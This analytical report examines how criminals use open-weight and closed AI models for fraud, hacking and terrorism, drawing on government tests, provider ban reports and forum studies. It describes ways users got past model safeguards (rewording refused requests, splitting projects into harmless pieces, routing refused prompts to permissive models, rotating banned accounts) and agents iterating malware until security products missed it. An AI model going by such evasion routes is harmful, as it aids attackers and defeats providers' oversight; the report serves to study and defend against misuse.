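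Savings of this size matter to someone who sends millions of messages or scans thousands of networks. They would hardly influence the fraudster in the earlier example, who stood to make $10,000 from a single crime. Offenders who use stolen accounts don't pay the advertised price anyway.

These prices are also for hosted use, where the developer can see every request. An attacker who wants to use the same model unobserved has to find a machine with enough memory to run it, and no longer gets the low price.

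Memory is the main obstacle to running these models. Nvidia's H200, a widely used data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes. GLM-5.2, at 377 gigabytes when compressed, would need at least three of these chips, and Kimi K3, at 1,400, would need at least ten. These counts exclude the memory needed for the text the model is working on. A typical server holds eight chips, so Kimi K3 would need more than one server. Even one server costs far more than $1,000, the top of the lowest budget tier in Zhang's profiles of attackers.

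Renting a server is cheaper than buying one, but it is still poor value for one user. A company that hosts a model serves many customers from the same chips at once and charges each for a small share. Someone who rents a whole server pays for all of it, including idle time. If, for example, an eight-chip server cost $25 an hour and an attack took 20 hours, the bill would be $500, about eleven times the advertised price of the same work on GLM-5.2.

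A user can also load a large model into a workstation's ordinary memory, which costs less than data-centre chips but is far slower. At an assumed 10 tokens a second, writing a 300-token email would take half a minute, and writing 100 million tokens would take almost four months. An attack with that total would take less time, because much of the total is text the model rereads, and a model processes text faster than it generates it. Even then, a slow private machine is adequate for writing messages but nearly useless for a long automated attack.

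For people who run models privately, hardware therefore limits hacking much more than fraud. Organised groups can split the cost of a server or hide the rental behind a front company. A lone attacker who wants privacy will probably have to use a smaller model, and small models trail the best closed ones by much more than the three to seven months estimated above.

### What the models refuse

The leading open-weight models rarely refuse hacking requests, even before anyone alters them. Z.ai's official release of GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's 13 scenarios. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it attempting exploits or attacks in the government tests, and DeepSeek V4-Pro refused AISI's tasks only occasionally and inconsistently. The safety organisation SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive hacking tasks, nor any involving biology with both peaceful and harmful uses, according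 to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked some sensitive biology questions, though fewer than American models did, and seemed harder to trick than other Chinese open-weight models.

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers, compares GLM-5.3 with Anthropic's Claude models. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never got past Claude's. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in this result, but Irregular and the government institutes also met little resistance from Z.ai's models. The result for Claude covers only the techniques Anthropic tried.

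AISI and CAISI switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, but the versions on public sale keep them on. An attacker therefore has to choose between a weaker model that refuses nothing and a stronger one that may refuse. Suppose the closed model would complete an attack 65% of the time if it never refused, and the open-weight one 10% of the time, roughly as in the Kimi K3 test. The closed model then gives the attacker a better chance of success only if the chance of getting through the whole attack without a refusal is above about 15% (10 ÷ 65). Some of the strongest closed models are not available to attackers. Baptista and Chen noted that Anthropic offers Mythos 5, a version of Claude Fable 5 without its cybersecurity safeguards, only to organisations it has vetted.

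### Requests about terrorism

Hacking tests provide little evidence of how models respond to someone planning violence. Tech Against Terrorism, whose founder Adam Hadley argues that models stripped of their safeguards suit terrorists, built its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark to measure this. The pilot, in July 2026, graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 open-weight and four closed. The organisation had listed 152 ways to misuse AI for terrorism and tested 26 of them, all with written requests.

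The models refused outright 57% of the time. In another 15% of cases, they warned that the request was dangerous but answered it. About a third of all responses gave real help with building weapons or preparing attacks meant to kill many people, beyond what a normal web search would provide.

The testers wrote each request in versions that differed only in the purpose the user stated. Models complied with 17% of requests when the user declared a harmful purpose and 42% when the user gave a research purpose. Many refusals evidently depend on users being honest about their purpose. Compliance also varied by topic. Models refused about 80% of requests about explosives, but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about avoiding detection or using AI to plan and carry out operations. Developers seem to have prepared for the most obvious questions but neglected those about a terrorist group's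 everyday work.

Closed models were not clearly safer than open-weight ones in the pilot. Anthropic's Claude and the open-weight Falcon3, from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, were the safest, with the Chinese developer MiniMax's model close behind. How thoroughly a developer trains its model to refuse apparently matters more than whether it publishes the weights, as long as nobody removes that training. The pilot also included two modified open-weight models from which other people had removed it, and these complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

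The pilot was too small to settle the comparison. It averaged about 90 responses per model, or three to four for each kind of misuse. Only four of the 27 models were closed, so the pooled figures mostly describe open-weight models, and 42% is not a reliable estimate of how often ChatGPT or Claude would help a terrorist who claimed to be a researcher. The two stripped models also raise the averages. If every model answered the same number of requests, they account for about 7 of the 43 percentage points of responses that were not outright refusals.

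Each test consisted of one request and one answer. Tech Against Terrorism calls its figures a lower bound because a persistent user could rephrase a refused request or approach it gradually. That is reasonable for what the models would eventually write, but persistence also gives a closed provider more to notice, and the pilot did not test account reviews, bans or reports to the police. Someone who spends weeks planning an attack could face a very different risk of being caught with a closed model than with an open-weight one, even if the two had identical scores.

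Hadley directs the benchmark and wants developers to run tests like it before releasing a model, so he has a stake in showing that such tests are needed. Other researchers could check the grading by scoring the same responses independently. This would be most useful for judgements that an answer went beyond a web search, which are harder to make consistently than spotting a refusal.

### Whether removing refusals damages a model

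A model stripped of its refusals is useful only if its answers are good. Removing refusals can change a model's other behaviour, because the same weights hold its refusal training and its knowledge. Tech Against Terrorism reports that some stripped models perform measurably worse than the originals and can behave quite differently.

The damage from removing refusals probably varies with the method and the model. Researchers have removed refusals from Kimi K2, which has one trillion parameters, so size alone does not prevent removal. But Tech Against Terrorism knew of no developer of a major open-weight model that had tried to remove its own model's refusals and published the results.

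Whether stripping a model's safeguards damages it hardly matters for hacking at present, because GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 attempted attacks in their original form. Stripping matters more for subjects that models usually refuse, such as explosives, where errors are also harder to catch. People with no training have the most reason to want a stripped model, but they are also the least able to judge one, and may not discover a mistake in its instructions for a weapon until the weapon fails. A hacker finds out within seconds whether a piece of code runs.

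### When the gap matters

The several-month lag of open-weight models matters to an attacker only if those models can't yet do the task. If closed models can first do a task in January and open-weight models can do it in June, an attacker needs a closed model for it only until June. After that, either kind will do, even if the best closed models stay five months ahead on new tasks.

Models that are now several generations old could already produce most of the writing fraudsters need, including fluent messages, translations and believable profiles. None of the tests described here measured scams directly, but Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for a home graphics card match the best models of a year earlier or less. If that still holds, a good gaming computer can now run a model close to the leading ones of late 2025. For routine fraud, r in the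 earlier formula (the harm an attempt does on an open-weight model relative to a closed one) would be close to 1. Fraudsters who stay with closed models would then probably be doing so because those models are convenient and familiar, and a narrower capability gap would not make them switch.

For difficult hacking, r depends heavily on the task. Kimi K3 was about 0.6 as useful as the best closed models when judged by steps completed in the simulated attack, about 0.15 when judged by completed attacks, and 0 when judged by the most serious browser exploits. Z.ai's figures for GLM-5.3 are much closer to those of the leading models. It scored 84.5% on a test of finding and confirming flaws, slightly above the 83.8% that Z.ai reported for Mythos 5. On turning flaws into working attacks, it scored 54.4%, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5.

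GLM-5.3 can already do some work that is valuable to criminals. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave it security fixes for Firefox that the developers had published but not yet delivered to users. In a controlled test, it reverse-engineered the fixes to produce working exploits for six versions of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. An attacker with that budget and a few days before users update has little need for a better model.

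The months of delay still give defenders time to fix flaws. Fasano and colleagues say that organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had anything comparable. By the time open-weight models reach the same level, some of the flaws they could have exploited will be gone, at least from systems whose owners install updates. Defenders can't use the delay in the same way against fraud, because no patch stops people from believing a well-written message.

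## What AI companies report about the accounts they ban

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish reports on people they catch misusing their models. These reports describe what offenders asked for, and sometimes what they did after a refusal or a ban. The reports are much weaker evidence of how many offenders use closed models.

### How companies produce these reports

An investigation usually begins when an automatic system flags an account or someone outside the company sends a tip. Investigators study what the user asked for, look for linked accounts and compare their findings with public sources. The company then bans the accounts, adjusts its detection systems and may pass information to the authorities or to other AI companies. Only a few cases reach the public. OpenAI described ten in its June 2025 report. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers December 2025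 to August 2026 and presents the most notable and novel cases the company found, which it noted were not typical.

Investigators learn more about an operation's preparation than about its results. Anthropic can see someone writing propaganda with Claude, but has to search social media to find out whether anyone read it. OpenAI estimated romance scammers' earnings mainly from what the scammers typed, and could not verify the estimates.

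No company can see what its users do with a rival's model or a local one, unless those users reveal it by pasting in a document or asking for technical help. The number of known cases involving several models is therefore a minimum.

Google can partly get around this problem. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on misuse of Gemini, Google's own model, and on the work of Mandiant, a Google business that investigates break-ins regardless of the tools used. In one case, criminals planning a mass attack had a program that exploited a previously unknown software flaw. Its code contained long explanatory comments and an invented severity score, both typical of AI. Google was highly confident that the criminals had used an AI model, but did not believe it was Gemini. The case doesn't show whether the model was closed or open-weight.

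Banned accounts are a poor guide to what share of attackers use closed models or what share are careless. Suppose that 500 attackers use local models and 500 use a closed one, and that 400 of the closed-model users are careless and 100 are careful. If the provider catches 30% of the careless users and 3% of the careful ones, it will ban 120 careless users and three careful ones. Anyone who looked only at the banned accounts would conclude that all attackers use closed models and that 98% of them are careless, when only half use closed models and 80% of those are careless.

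The reports are better evidence that a certain kind of user exists than of how common such users are. One well-documented case of a skilled spy using Claude proves that some skilled spies use it, even if such cases are rare.

Companies also have a commercial interest in showing that their safeguards work, and they decide which cases to publish. This makes their admissions of failure more credible, and Anthropic made several. For example, it found that Claude had refused explicit requests from Iranian security units to profile people, but had not refused many of their requests for help building surveillance software.

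### A study of 832 banned accounts

The largest set of cases is in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, by Anthropic researchers Guru, Moix and Klein (2026). It covers 832 accounts that the company banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers included only accounts with enough detail to classify under MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hacking techniques, and recorded 13,873 uses of those techniques.

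The researchers gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding three parts: the user's threat profile, how much the model contributed to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. Because the parts are added rather than multiplied, a zero in one doesn't reduce the whole score to zero, so someone who builds working malware can still score highly without a known victim. The score is a guide to which cases deserve attention and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

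About two-thirds of the users sought help developing malware. Only 54 used Claude to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network, but they had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, appeared in 80% of the cases. An agent can write a program, run it and correct its mistakes over many steps with little supervision. The 80% figure may overstate how common agents are among malicious users, because the researchers selected accounts with detailed evidence and long agent sessions leave detailed records. Users of Claude Code had about the same risk scores as people who used only the ordinary chat service.

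The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the study to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the increase. The score counts the model's contribution, so a more capable model could also raise it even if users' requests stayed the same. But the requests also changed, and more users asked for help inside networks they had already broken into.

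Technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the risk score, accounting for about 8% of its variation. The users who got the most dangerous help from Claude were often not the most skilled.

The banned accounts also included skilled users. The group with the maximum score of 100 had carried out an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 and suspected was state-sponsored. Its members connected Claude Code to ordinary hacking tools, and the agent carried out much of the attack on its own. People who can do that can almost certainly install an open-weight model, so a lack of skill can't explain why they used a hosted one. The study can't show whether most skilled hackers make the same choice, because those who use only local models don't appear in Anthropic's data.

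### What two hacking groups got from Claude

Two cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report show how AI agents help people who already know how to hack. The first group, which Anthropic calls GTG-20006, included a Russian speaker. Anthropic's findings fit public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage operation. GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and stole material from companies that make drones and drone parts.

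The group used AI to register web addresses, send phishing emails and sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. It also had agents test whether security products could detect its malware. If a product detected it, the agents rewrote the malware and retested it until it evaded detection. The human operator intervened mainly to adjust Claude Code's instructions.

The second group, GTG-10007, consisted of Chinese speakers who probably lived in Changsha, in Hunan province. Two of them were undergraduates, and one was applying for a job in offensive hacking at a Chinese security company. The group targeted about fifty organisations. A lead agent divided the work among many others, and each session used saved notes to continue where the last had stopped. Thirteen agents collected material on a schedule from websites, including American military sites. Another set of agents looked for flaws in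 network equipment and found more than a dozen possible new ones in a month.

Claude kept working for both groups while they did other things. Much of the software that makes this possible is available without Claude. PentAGI, a free hacking framework, has many of the same features, and people can connect Claude Code to other companies' models. Claude's reliability on long tasks is harder to replace, since open-weight models lagged on such tasks in the government tests. That reliability may be why these groups chose Claude, but Anthropic did not compare Claude with an open-weight model on the same work.

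The choice also had drawbacks. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, so the Hunan group had to get around a block to use it, whereas it could have downloaded DeepSeek or Qwen for free. Neither group had much reason to fear arrest by American police, but detection could harm a spying operation beyond the loss of an account. Anthropic published the names of GTG-20006's malware and one operator's online alias, and it shared intelligence from its investigations with authorities and other companies. In the earlier formula, L was the value of the group's tools and secrecy. The group either thought detection was unlikely or considered the extra speed worth the risk.

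OpenAI's *Vixen and Keyhole Panda* (2025), a case study of hackers linked to the Chinese state, described a much smaller benefit. It found no evidence that ChatGPT had given the hackers abilities they couldn't have got from public sources. Models improved a great deal over the following year, which probably explains some of the difference. But each company was judging its own product, and neither could observe what the hackers would have achieved with another model.

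### Different models for different work

The hackers in that 2025 case also asked ChatGPT for help installing local models such as DeepSeek. In another case, users probably based in China asked it for simple instructions to install FaceFusion, a face-swapping program, on their own computer. According to OpenAI, they described themselves as novice programmers and uploaded a screenshot of the computer's specifications. A hosted chatbot can therefore help users get through the set-up work that keeps many people from using local models.

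Several other operations divided their work between models:

| Operation | Work done with a closed model | Work done with other models |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service | Claude: designing and coding the system | Local models: running it |
| Chinese military researcher | Claude: building software to pick targets for radar jamming | A self-hosted model connected to that software |
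| Network of deceptive dating apps | Claude: conversations with users | A small model for suggested replies and photo checks; another for profile pictures |
| Fake news for rural Bangladesh | Claude: headlines, stories and image prompts | Probably other companies' image generators |
| Russian propaganda in Africa | ChatGPT: articles and social media posts | Apparently Gemini: images |

The Malian system was built to monitor about 25 million SIM cards and to produce a file on any phone number. A single consultant used Claude to do most of the engineering, but the finished system ran entirely on the intelligence service's own computers. Anthropic's ban on the consultant stopped the design work but did not affect the system already in place. An intelligence service has obvious reasons not to send intercepted calls to an American company, and a local model can't be switched off from abroad. For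 such a customer, a closed model may be better for building the system and a local one safer for running it.

The dating apps divided up the work differently. In two weeks of April 2026, Claude talked to at least 25,000 users through more than 4,700 fake profiles. A weaker model suggested replies for the paid workers whose profiles were mixed in with the fake ones. The operators seem to have used the more capable model for conversations that had to continue without human help, and the weaker one where a worker would check the replies. Saving money is a likely motive, though Anthropic did not report one.

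Some operators used American models when they could easily have used Chinese ones. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups, both probably in China, that used ChatGPT for posts criticising American data centres and technology policy. Both had to use VPNs, which disguise a user's location, because OpenAI does not offer its models in China. OpenAI said it could not determine why they chose ChatGPT. One group was posing as ordinary Americans, so it may have wanted more natural English, or it may have used ChatGPT out of habit.

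That group had planned carefully to keep Facebook from noticing its coordination, including by using backup accounts and keeping its accounts' activity separate. It then gave these plans to ChatGPT to edit. Operators at three Iranian propaganda institutions were similarly inconsistent. They reached Claude through VPNs and foreign phone numbers but repeatedly named their employers, jobs and locations in their conversations. People in blocked countries need to hide their location to get access, so using a VPN doesn't show that the operators expected anyone to read what they wrote.

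Anthropic reports that two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, secretly passed some requests for their hosted models to Claude and returned its answers as their own. It says Moonshot passed on almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. One Moonshot customer, whom Anthropic thought was probably linked to the Chinese military, had uploaded surveillance footage of a person to what appeared to be Moonshot's Kimi model. A DeepSeek customer was working with data from an agency of Russia's defence ministry. Anthropic is not a neutral source, because it competes with both companies and accuses them of copying its models. If its account is right, some users who believed they had avoided American monitoring had not, and anyone who wanted to be sure of avoiding it would have needed a local model.

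### What users did after a refusal

In many published cases, users responded to a refusal by rewording the request. Claude refused to help a Russian propagandist in the Central African Republic name real people as militants, so the propagandist attributed the claims to anonymous sources. A company selling election manipulation in Malaysia negotiated milder wording after refusals and continued the project. In China, a police academy student got past a refusal and obtained a report that named ten private citizens for the police to control.

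Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer who used free accounts. Its safeguards worked less consistently when the developer split the project into harmless-looking pieces. The refusals evidently slowed the developer, who still continued the project and kept using Claude.

These cases probably exaggerate how often refused users stay. A person who gives up after one refusal, or switches models, has much less contact with the provider and is unlikely to become a published case. So most of what providers know about the effect of refusals comes from the most persistent users.

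A platform for life scientists shows how refused requests can move elsewhere without the user doing anything. It gave dozens of researchers, many of them virologists, access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. In May 2026 Anthropic's filters blocked a request as too dangerous. The user wanted help with a grant application for work to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The work was to take place at a military institute, though Anthropic did not claim that the researchers intended harm, and such work can also support vaccine development.

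The platform's developer had built a system that sent requests to a competitor's model if Claude would refuse them. After Anthropic banned the accounts, the developer changed the system to send biology questions to more permissive models from the start. A test checked that Claude never received prompts it would reject. Anthropic did not identify the other models or give their access terms, so although the bans displaced this activity, it may not have moved to an open-weight model.

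Such a system weakens monitoring as well as refusals. Anthropic still receives the harmless requests, but the ones most likely to worry an investigator go elsewhere. An account that used to attract attention may then look ordinary, even though its owner is doing the same work.

### Returning after a ban

The biology platform's developer was using Claude again within days of the ban, and within weeks had consumer subscriptions under new identities. One propagandist in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts. According to OpenAI, the probably Russian operation that wrote prompts for outside video models had returned to ChatGPT after an earlier ban. A tip from OpenAI about a returning user also led Anthropic to a political campaign in Kenya that was using Claude.

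Google Threat Intelligence Group found that attackers had begun creating accounts automatically. They used free trials and switched between accounts to get anonymous access to premium models, and some bought access from resellers. The group's report also describes PROMPTSPY, Android malware that sends a description of the victim's screen to Gemini and follows the instructions it gets back. Its operators could replace the access key remotely if Google cut one off. Operators of this kind of malware have a practical reason to use a hosted model, since a large model won't run on a victim's phone. Google disabled the accounts and other resources behind PROMPTSPY.

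These cases fit the pattern from encrypted phones and dark-web markets, where people mostly moved to the closest substitute. For a banned user, that is often the same model, used through an account in another name. But a company can recognise a returning user only on its own service or through a tip. It would lose sight of users who moved to a local model after a ban, and could wrongly conclude that the ban had stopped them.

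Repeated bans still make users spend time and money on new accounts, and Anthropic can require suspicious users to verify their identity. The Bangladeshi propagandist, who produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories, evidently thought new accounts were worth the time and money.

### Why Anthropic found no attacks on its most guarded models

All the hacking operations in Anthropic's September 2026 report used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The company found no malicious hacking on Fable, the most capable model it offers to the public, or on the restricted Mythos. It said these models have safeguards that greatly reduce their ability to carry out harmful hacking tasks.

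For Mythos, restricted access is probably the main explanation. Criminals did want Anthropic's unreleased models. One Russian-speaking group attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, with the stated goal of getting a Claude model before its release. It tried more than a dozen ways to reach one, and all of them failed.

Fable is harder to explain, because anyone with a suitable account can use it. Attackers may be deterred because they expect it to refuse. The best evidence for this comes from the Chinese developer Z.ai, which tried to copy Fable's hacking ability by collecting its answers to train its own model. According to Anthropic, the safeguards degraded these attempts until Z.ai gave up. Its employees then switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, explicitly because they thought the safeguards on those were weaker. Z.ai is a large company with unusual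 aims, so criminals may not behave the same way.

Z.ai's switch is also evidence that users move to less guarded closed models. Similarly, a biology researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals exchanged thousands of messages over several weeks with Sonnet 4 and then Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's weakest models, because filters on the stronger ones blocked such work. Anthropic judged that these models had mostly given clerical help with planning and data analysis. If so, the safeguards reduced the harm without making the researcher leave, and Anthropic could still see the conversations.

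Price may have mattered to some users. The Iranian malware developer used free accounts, and people running thousands of automated tasks have reason to choose a cheaper model. Price can't have mattered much to those who ran their attacks on stolen access keys, because somebody else paid. Many attackers may not have needed a better model. GTG-20006 and GTG-10007 both ran large operations on models less capable than Fable.

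Timing would also have reduced the number of cases. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in 2026, so attackers could use it for only part of the period the report covers. Investigations also take time, so a group that started using Fable in July might not have appeared in a report published in September.

Finally, Anthropic may have missed some misuse, since its failures elsewhere show that it doesn't detect everything. An attacker skilled enough to get past Fable's safeguards would probably be better than most at hiding from investigators. To tell these explanations apart, outsiders would need to know how many harmful requests each model blocked, how much people used each model, and whether blocked users then tried another model. Anthropic could count how often blocked users switched between its own models, but not the requests they sent to a rival's model or one running locally.

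How much harm Fable's safeguards prevented depends on whether attackers gave up or moved to Opus and, if they moved, on how much more they could have done with Fable. That difference might be small for GTG-20006, which was already breaking into government systems with the weaker models. It would be larger for an attacker who needed to find new flaws in well-defended software, where the strongest models have the clearest advantage.

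## What criminal markets discuss and sell

An AI company sees only the people who use its own models. People on criminal forums and messaging channels compare models from different developers, complain about bans, and buy and sell accounts. Researchers who read these discussions can learn about some choices that AI companies miss. But forum members also boast, advertise and lie, and researchers can't check most of what they say.

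### Why mentions are a poor measure of use

Forum users mentioned ChatGPT 550% more often than any other AI model in 2025 (six and a half times as often), according to the security company CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report*. They also often mentioned Gemini, Grok, Claude and DeepSeek. They mentioned WormGPT, a name under which people sell AI models for crime, much less.

CrowdStrike's figure is weaker evidence that criminals prefer closed models than the company's website suggests. The website describes it as a count from "criminal forums", but according to the full report, the users included non-criminals and the figure mainly reflects ChatGPT's general popularity. Some people also write "ChatGPT" when they mean any language model. Mentions of a model rose when its developer released a new version or the service went down, and the largest rise for Grok came after it produced racist,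 antisemitic and explicit content. People can post about these events without ever using the model for a crime.

A model's name does not show how someone uses it. CrowdStrike classed DeepSeek as self-hosted, but DeepSeek's developer also runs it for customers, so a person who mentions it may not be avoiding monitoring.

Hosted models probably get mentioned more than their share of use warrants, because their users have outages, bans and rule changes to complain about, while a downloaded model stays the same. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report*, which drew on more than 22 million illicit posts about AI from the first half of 2026, found that individuals increasingly run automated tools locally and have less need to seek help on underground networks. The people with the best private set-ups may therefore be among the hardest to find on forums.

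Discussion of a method can decline even as its use grows. Hughes and colleagues found that threads about automated article writing peaked early and then declined. They suggest that the methods had started to work, so people had less to ask. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026) sorted fraud discussions on the dark-web forum Dread into six stages of a fraud. Most talk of AI came in the stage where fraudsters build up their capabilities, and posts about AI in that stage drew no more engagement than other posts. Posts about AI drew noticeably more engagement in the acquisition stage, where AI rarely came up. AI had apparently become routine for some of the work but was still new for the rest.

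The amount of AI talk that researchers find also depends on where and how they search. In an earlier count, Sophos found fewer than 150 posts about language models in a year on one prominent Russian-language forum, compared with more than 1,000 about cryptocurrency. By July 2026 Hughes and colleagues had collected 175,290 threads, but they had searched for words as common as "model" and "prompt". In their original sample, which ended in December 2025, no AI topic they identified exceeded 100 threads in any month. They also used a language model to pick out threads about AI-assisted coding and hacking, but those threads alone gave a misleading picture of the forums because they left out more common uses of AI that appeared in random samples. A security company that looks only for posts about AI hacking could be misled in the same way.

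### Whether criminals are abandoning commercial models

The security company ReliaQuest (2026) said in a press release that criminals had come to prefer open-weight models without safeguards, such as Qwen, Dolphin and Mistral. In June 2026, a Russian news article based on the press release made a stronger claim, that hackers were boycotting the big commercial models en masse (Antipov, 2026). The article's title, *Хакеры массово бойкотируют ChatGPT, Claude и Gemini*, includes Gemini, which the press release did not mention.

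*What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums*, the ReliaQuest research behind the press release, was even more cautious, stating only that the more durable preference "appears to be shifting". ReliaQuest's analysts read forum discussions and illustrated their findings with individual posts. They gave no count of users or posts and no earlier figure for comparison, so their work can't show how many criminals changed models.

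ReliaQuest's findings are better evidence of why some criminals would want to run models locally. Forum members valued models that would finish a job without refusing halfway through, and many seemed willing to accept weaker performance in return. Privacy was another attraction. One user of a Russian-language forum complained that the censorship in GPT models grew with every update and had made them unusable. But ReliaQuest also found people trading ways around the safeguards of Claude, Grok and ChatGPT, and paying for premium accounts, which suggests they had not given up on closed models.

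These complaints are compatible with the rush to Claude that Hughes and colleagues saw in the same months, if forum members choose a model for each task. Most of the members who turned to Claude wanted help with ordinary programming, which it has no reason to refuse, while ReliaQuest's complainants wanted help with hacking. The two studies may also have drawn on different forums. CrowdStrike's investigations of real attacks offer some support for the idea that criminals choose models by task. Punk Spider, the most active ransomware group CrowdStrike tracked in 2025, used scripts that Gemini wrote for one part of its attacks and scripts that DeepSeek probably wrote for another.

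ThreatDown (2026), another security company, likewise found that criminals increasingly rent access to legitimate leading models. It also found 6,644 models on Hugging Face that their publishers advertised as free of safeguards. These had more than 22 million downloads in 30 days, but one person or program can download a model repeatedly, and many people who dislike refusals are not criminals.

Counts of "uncensored" models also depend on the definition. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) identified 11,598 of them on Hugging Face. The most popular, with over 19 million downloads, was Mistral-7B-v0.1, an unmodified model that its developer had released without moderation. The study found only 32 listings related to uncensored models on three criminal forums.

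### What members say about logs, limits and usefulness

Many forum members know that AI providers can read what they type. Benoît Dupont and colleagues analysed more than 160 cybercrime forum conversations over seven months, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *How Hackers Are Thinking About AI*. Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows* reported that members treated their prompts and chat histories as sensitive data that a platform could monitor and store, and advised each other to reveal less about themselves. They were also wary of AI services run by other criminals, which might keep logs, contain hidden backdoors or intercept stolen data.

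These forum users are much more careful than the scam workers who told ChatGPT what they did for a living. Forums are likely to attract the more careful group, since people who never think about logging don't start discussions about it.

Hughes and colleagues found that many members also hit the usage limits on their accounts quickly and looked for cheap premium ones, which helped to sustain an active trade in accounts. Members also asked for help in returning after a ban. They used to make similar requests about social media accounts. Members described DeepSeek as less strictly guarded than American models, which gave them a hosted alternative that needed no set-up.

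Fraudsters' discussion of AI is mostly about preparation. *All the Pieces Matter!* found only 8 references to AI among more than 1,000 events in the last two stages of fraud, execution and extraction. The first reference came 18 months after ChatGPT's release in one stage and 27 months after in the other. The paper concludes that its findings only partly support the common claim that AI makes crime easy for everyone. If fraudsters mainly use AI for early work such as drafting text, many of their requests will look harmless to a provider, and they will have less need for a model without safeguards.

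### WormGPT and its successors

WormGPT, a chatbot its makers advertised for criminal use, went on sale on a hacking forum in June 2023 for about €60 to €100 a month. They based it on GPT-J, an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI, and closed the project that August after heavy press attention.

Hughes and colleagues quote people who claimed to have developed a widely reported criminal chatbot. These people called it "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT" and complained that journalists ignored how easily anyone could get the same results. They said it used GPT-J, which people could run themselves.

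By 2025 other sellers were using the WormGPT name for products based on Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, and on xAI's Grok. Similar products appeared under names such as FraudGPT, Evil-GPT and OnionGPT, which Cisco Talos found advertised on Dread.

Some criminals used WormGPT, with poor results. CrowdStrike found the same encryption flaws in two types of ransomware, FunkLocker and RALord, and traced the flaws to templates that WormGPT produces. Ransomware makes money only if victims can't unlock their own files, so flawed encryption is a serious defect.

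Forum members seem to have been more curious about these products than satisfied with them. In the threads that Hughes and colleagues read, people asked for free access, speculated about the future of hacking and posted conversations in which a chatbot discussed something illicit. The researchers saw no significant evidence of anyone using one successfully, and discussion declined from early 2024. The Russian security company BI.ZONE tested the most popular uncensored models and reported in *Dark AI* that none produced a ready-to-use tool. The best scripts had a sound structure, but important parts were broken or only partly worked.

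Many of these products are less original than their sellers claim. In February 2026, Google reported on Xanthorox, which its sellers advertised as a custom-made AI system for attacks. It actually ran on open-source tools and public models, including Google's Gemini, and relied on stolen access keys, according to ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks*. A product like this is called a wrapper because it puts a new interface around somebody else's model.

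BI.ZONE's *Threat Zone 2026* (2026) drew on more than 7,400 posts about AI from underground forums and Telegram channels, of which 22% concerned uncensored models. About 30% of the products were modified public models that came with prompts for bypassing restrictions, and the other 70% were open-source models trained further to produce malicious content. Rapid7 (2026) similarly concluded that most sellers rely on existing models.

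Some sellers promise privacy or reduced logging, according to Rapid7, but the underlying model affects how private the product can be. If the product is a wrapper around a closed model, the model's provider still receives the customer's requests, though under the seller's account or a stolen one. The provider can shut the product down by cutting off that access. If the seller runs an open-weight model on its own machines, the seller sees the requests but no AI company does.

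### Why criminals adapt existing models

ReliaQuest reported that someone on a Russian-language forum asked why nobody had built a highly capable "AI hacker". Members answered that such a model would have to process far more information at once than current ones can, would still make things up, and would cost more than most criminals could afford. These answers partly confuse training a leading model from scratch with building a hacking tool around an existing one. Forum members cannot train a leading model, and Hughes and colleagues thought that essentially nobody in the underground could. Building a tool around an existing model is much easier, as the groups using Claude have shown.

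Even that takes skill, which people can buy. ReliaQuest recorded these advertised prices:

| What was for sale | Price |
|---|---|
| Subscription to a WormGPT copycat | $15 or $50 a month |
| Account meant for vetted security professionals | $140, later up to $600 |
| Access keys for several AI models | 80% below the official price |
| Face-swapping software said to beat AI detection | $800 |
| Custom-built AI product | $1,500 to more than $8,000 |

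The copycats cost less than the original WormGPT did in 2023. Competition may explain this, since anyone can now download a better model for free. Lin and colleagues found experienced forum members teaching newcomers to build cheap alternatives to WormGPT and FraudGPT, and sharing scripts. People who still pay presumably do so to avoid the set-up work, as they do with other criminal services. BI.ZONE found subscriptions from $6 to $990 a month, a range so wide that some customers are probably paying for a brand name or getting cheated.

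An advertisement doesn't show that anyone bought the product, but prices can still be informative if researchers track them over time. Hughes and colleagues suggest using the prices sellers charge for forbidden AI-made images to measure how well some safeguards work. If safeguards improve, getting around them should become more expensive.

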